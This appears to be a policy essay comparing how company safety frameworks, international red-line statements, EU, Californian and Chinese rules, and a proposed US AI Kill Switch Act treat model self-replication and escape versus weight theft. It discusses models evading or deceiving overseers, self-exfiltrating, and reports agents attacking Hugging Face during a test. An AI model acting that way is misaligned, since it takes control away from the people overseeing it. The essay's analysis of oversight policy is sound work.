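Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The company dropped it in February 2025 and added thresholds for what it calls instrumental reasoning. A model meets these if it understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. The September 2025 version kept this approach and added more on models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down.

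A model could cross these thresholds without being able to install a copy of itself anywhere, while a small model that spread clumsily across badly protected machines might never cross them. Google DeepMind is therefore mainly asking whether a model would get around its overseers, and much less whether it could keep running afterwards.

### What the same frameworks require against theft

All three companies link their security requirements to what a model can do. A model that could help make a biological weapon needs strong protection because a thief could use it to make one. Most of the thresholds therefore involve protection against theft, although theft has no threshold of its own.

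| Framework | Place of replication | Protection against weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Trigger for level 3 | At level 3, criminals and other non-state attackers are unlikely to succeed, and states need significant expense |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | An example beside a checkpoint | Against non-state attackers at level 3, and against states at the highest research threshold |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No threshold | Part of the recommendations for three of the four thresholds |
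| OpenAI, December 2023 | Critical | Security to prevent exfiltration for any model rated high or critical before safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Research category | "High" security controls at the first threshold in all three tracked categories |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No threshold | Security that rises with the model's abilities, strictest for automated AI research |

Companies have more detailed rules against theft than against replication, but this doesn't prove that they consider theft worse. They can buy and check security, whereas nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model won't try to copy itself elsewhere. Security against thieves also gives some protection against such copying.

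The overlap is incomplete, because a model working inside a company is more like an employee than an outside hacker. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its level 3 security had to stop, reasoning that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the overall risk. That is sensible for theft, but a capable model may run as thousands of agents with access to internal systems. Anthropic's 2026 plan would deal with this more directly by recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for worrying behaviour by insiders, including "AI systems themselves".

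The 2026 policy is also less binding than it looks in the table. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. For the most capable models, it recommends security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels. The fifth is meant to stop the priority operations of the most capable states.

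### Two explanations for the demotions

Anthropic says replication was a poor proxy for danger. A model that can pass a few two-to-eight-hour tasks isn't necessarily hard to stop, and copies that survive may not do catastrophic harm. Richard Ngo had made much the same argument in the 2024 debate. Anthropic also replaced the threshold with one for automated AI research, which could lead to many dangerous abilities at once.

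A less charitable explanation is that the companies relaxed their thresholds as their models approached them. The timing fits, because models got much better at replication tasks between 2023 and 2026. Anthropic removed replication from its thresholds in February 2026, the same month it released Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest success rate in the experiment by Air and colleagues.

Anthropic also replaced the five sample tasks with other tests of autonomy before it changed the policy, as it acknowledges in a review of the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). It believes the new tests were better, though one could read the old policy as requiring a formal update first. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* concluded from the wording that the company hadn't clearly changed its policy but might have used a bad warning test.

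Losing the trigger probably made little difference to Anthropic's use of level 3. The company applied level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because of the risk from weapons, so they were in place before any model did well in Air and colleagues' experiment. The missing trigger matters at level 4. If Anthropic had only set the replication bar too low, it could have raised it. In 2023 it had already sketched a higher bar, a model that can replicate and avoid shutdown indefinitely in the real world, but it never made that sketch into a threshold.

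The poor-proxy explanation therefore explains the 2024 decision well, but it doesn't explain as well why Anthropic hasn't added a higher threshold since. The lack of one is still only weak evidence of bad faith, because Anthropic may expect models to cross the research threshold before they could survive a determined effort to remove them. This is plausible for large models, but the small models in Zhou and Freeman's October 2026 study might learn to spread long before they could do useful research.

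Zhou and Freeman work at Anthropic, so the company was warning about replication eight months after it dropped the threshold. The two positions are compatible because a company's thresholds apply only to its own models. Other developers had released most of the small models that worried Zhou and Freeman, and no Anthropic policy could withdraw them.

### International red lines

Scientists' statements have been much stricter than company policies. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on a list of red lines. The first was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This red line covered both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The signatories included the prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew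 Yao.

Two months later, 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement at the AI summit in Seoul. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by replicating autonomously without explicit human approval. The United States and Britain signed, but China did not. The ministers agreed to work on thresholds for such risks, which is a much weaker promise than a ban.

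The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* appeared in September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The organisers' list of examples includes a ban on systems that can replicate without human authorisation, though the call itself doesn't specify the lines.

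Weight theft is not among the red lines in the Beijing statement or the organisers' examples. This isn't good evidence that the signatories thought it less serious, because theft is already a crime and a red line is mainly a promise about what people will refuse to build or use. The Beijing red line on self-replication covers what a system is able to do, so one could argue that several open-weight models have crossed it since 2024, without consequences because the statement is not binding.

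### Laws and official frameworks

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, describes company policies as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Lawmakers kept loss of control on their lists of risks even as the companies gave replication less weight.

#### The European Union

Companies can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign must assess their most capable models for four kinds of risk. One is loss of control, and the code lists self-replication as a possible source of it. Signatories must also protect the weights against outsiders and insiders, explicitly including models that try to exfiltrate themselves.

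Signatories have five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including "(self-)exfiltration" of weights. The same deadline therefore applies whether someone steals the model or it escapes. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anybody can download. This exemption makes more sense for theft than for escape, because a thief would gain little from a weaker model, but copies of it could still spread.

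#### California

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These risks include a model evading the control of its developer or user and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also describe how they secure unreleased weights against transfer by "internal or external parties".

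A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Theft of weights and loss of control both count if they result in death or injury, so the law treats the two dangers almost the same. Copies could therefore spread over thousands of machines without becoming reportable on either ground, as long as nobody got hurt. The developer might still have to report the escape if the model had deceived it to get around its controls.

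The law now influences the companies as well. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to address specific regulatory obligations. The framework defines loss of control as the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition also covers evasion of control and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The quoted phrase closely resembles the EU code, and the rest resembles SB 53. OpenAI therefore still has to consider a model's escape for regulators, even though its main safety policy no longer tracks escape as a separate danger.

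#### China

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in 2024, warns that AI might one day acquire outside resources, replicate itself and try to seize control from humans. It discusses the theft of a model's parameters separately, mainly as a loss of trade secrets and intellectual property. A second version in 2025 made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. It doesn't formally rank the two dangers, but it describes self-replication as a threat to humanity and theft largely as a threat to the owner, which comes close to judging replication more serious.

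### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Lieu said such hacks made the bill urgent, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The bill was in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

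The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that took more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and that offer it to others through a service such as an API. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident. A company that violated the emergency provisions could be fined up to $20 million a day.

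One such incident is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The bill's examples include a model that gains access to its own weights without permission. On this point the bill treats escape as more serious than theft, since its list of incidents doesn't include theft by people. If a foreign state stole a model, the department would gain no emergency power.

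The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", although the Hugging Face attack began in a test. Its definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and OpenAI's controls had failed, so lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion would cover that attack.

A larger problem is that the duty covers only the copies a developer still runs. A replica with its own weights doesn't need the developer's servers, so it would keep running even if the government fined the company every day. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* also notes that a model might copy itself across the internet to avoid being switched off.

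The size limits also exclude the small open-weight models that could run on household devices, because these cost far less than $100 million to train. A developer that only posts weights for download, and doesn't offer the model as a service, wouldn't be covered however large its model was.

A kill switch could still help before a model escapes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could have stopped them at any time if it had realised what they were doing. The bill would also require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights and activity records. If copies had already escaped, investigators could use the records to trace them and study the weights for a weakness that the copies share.
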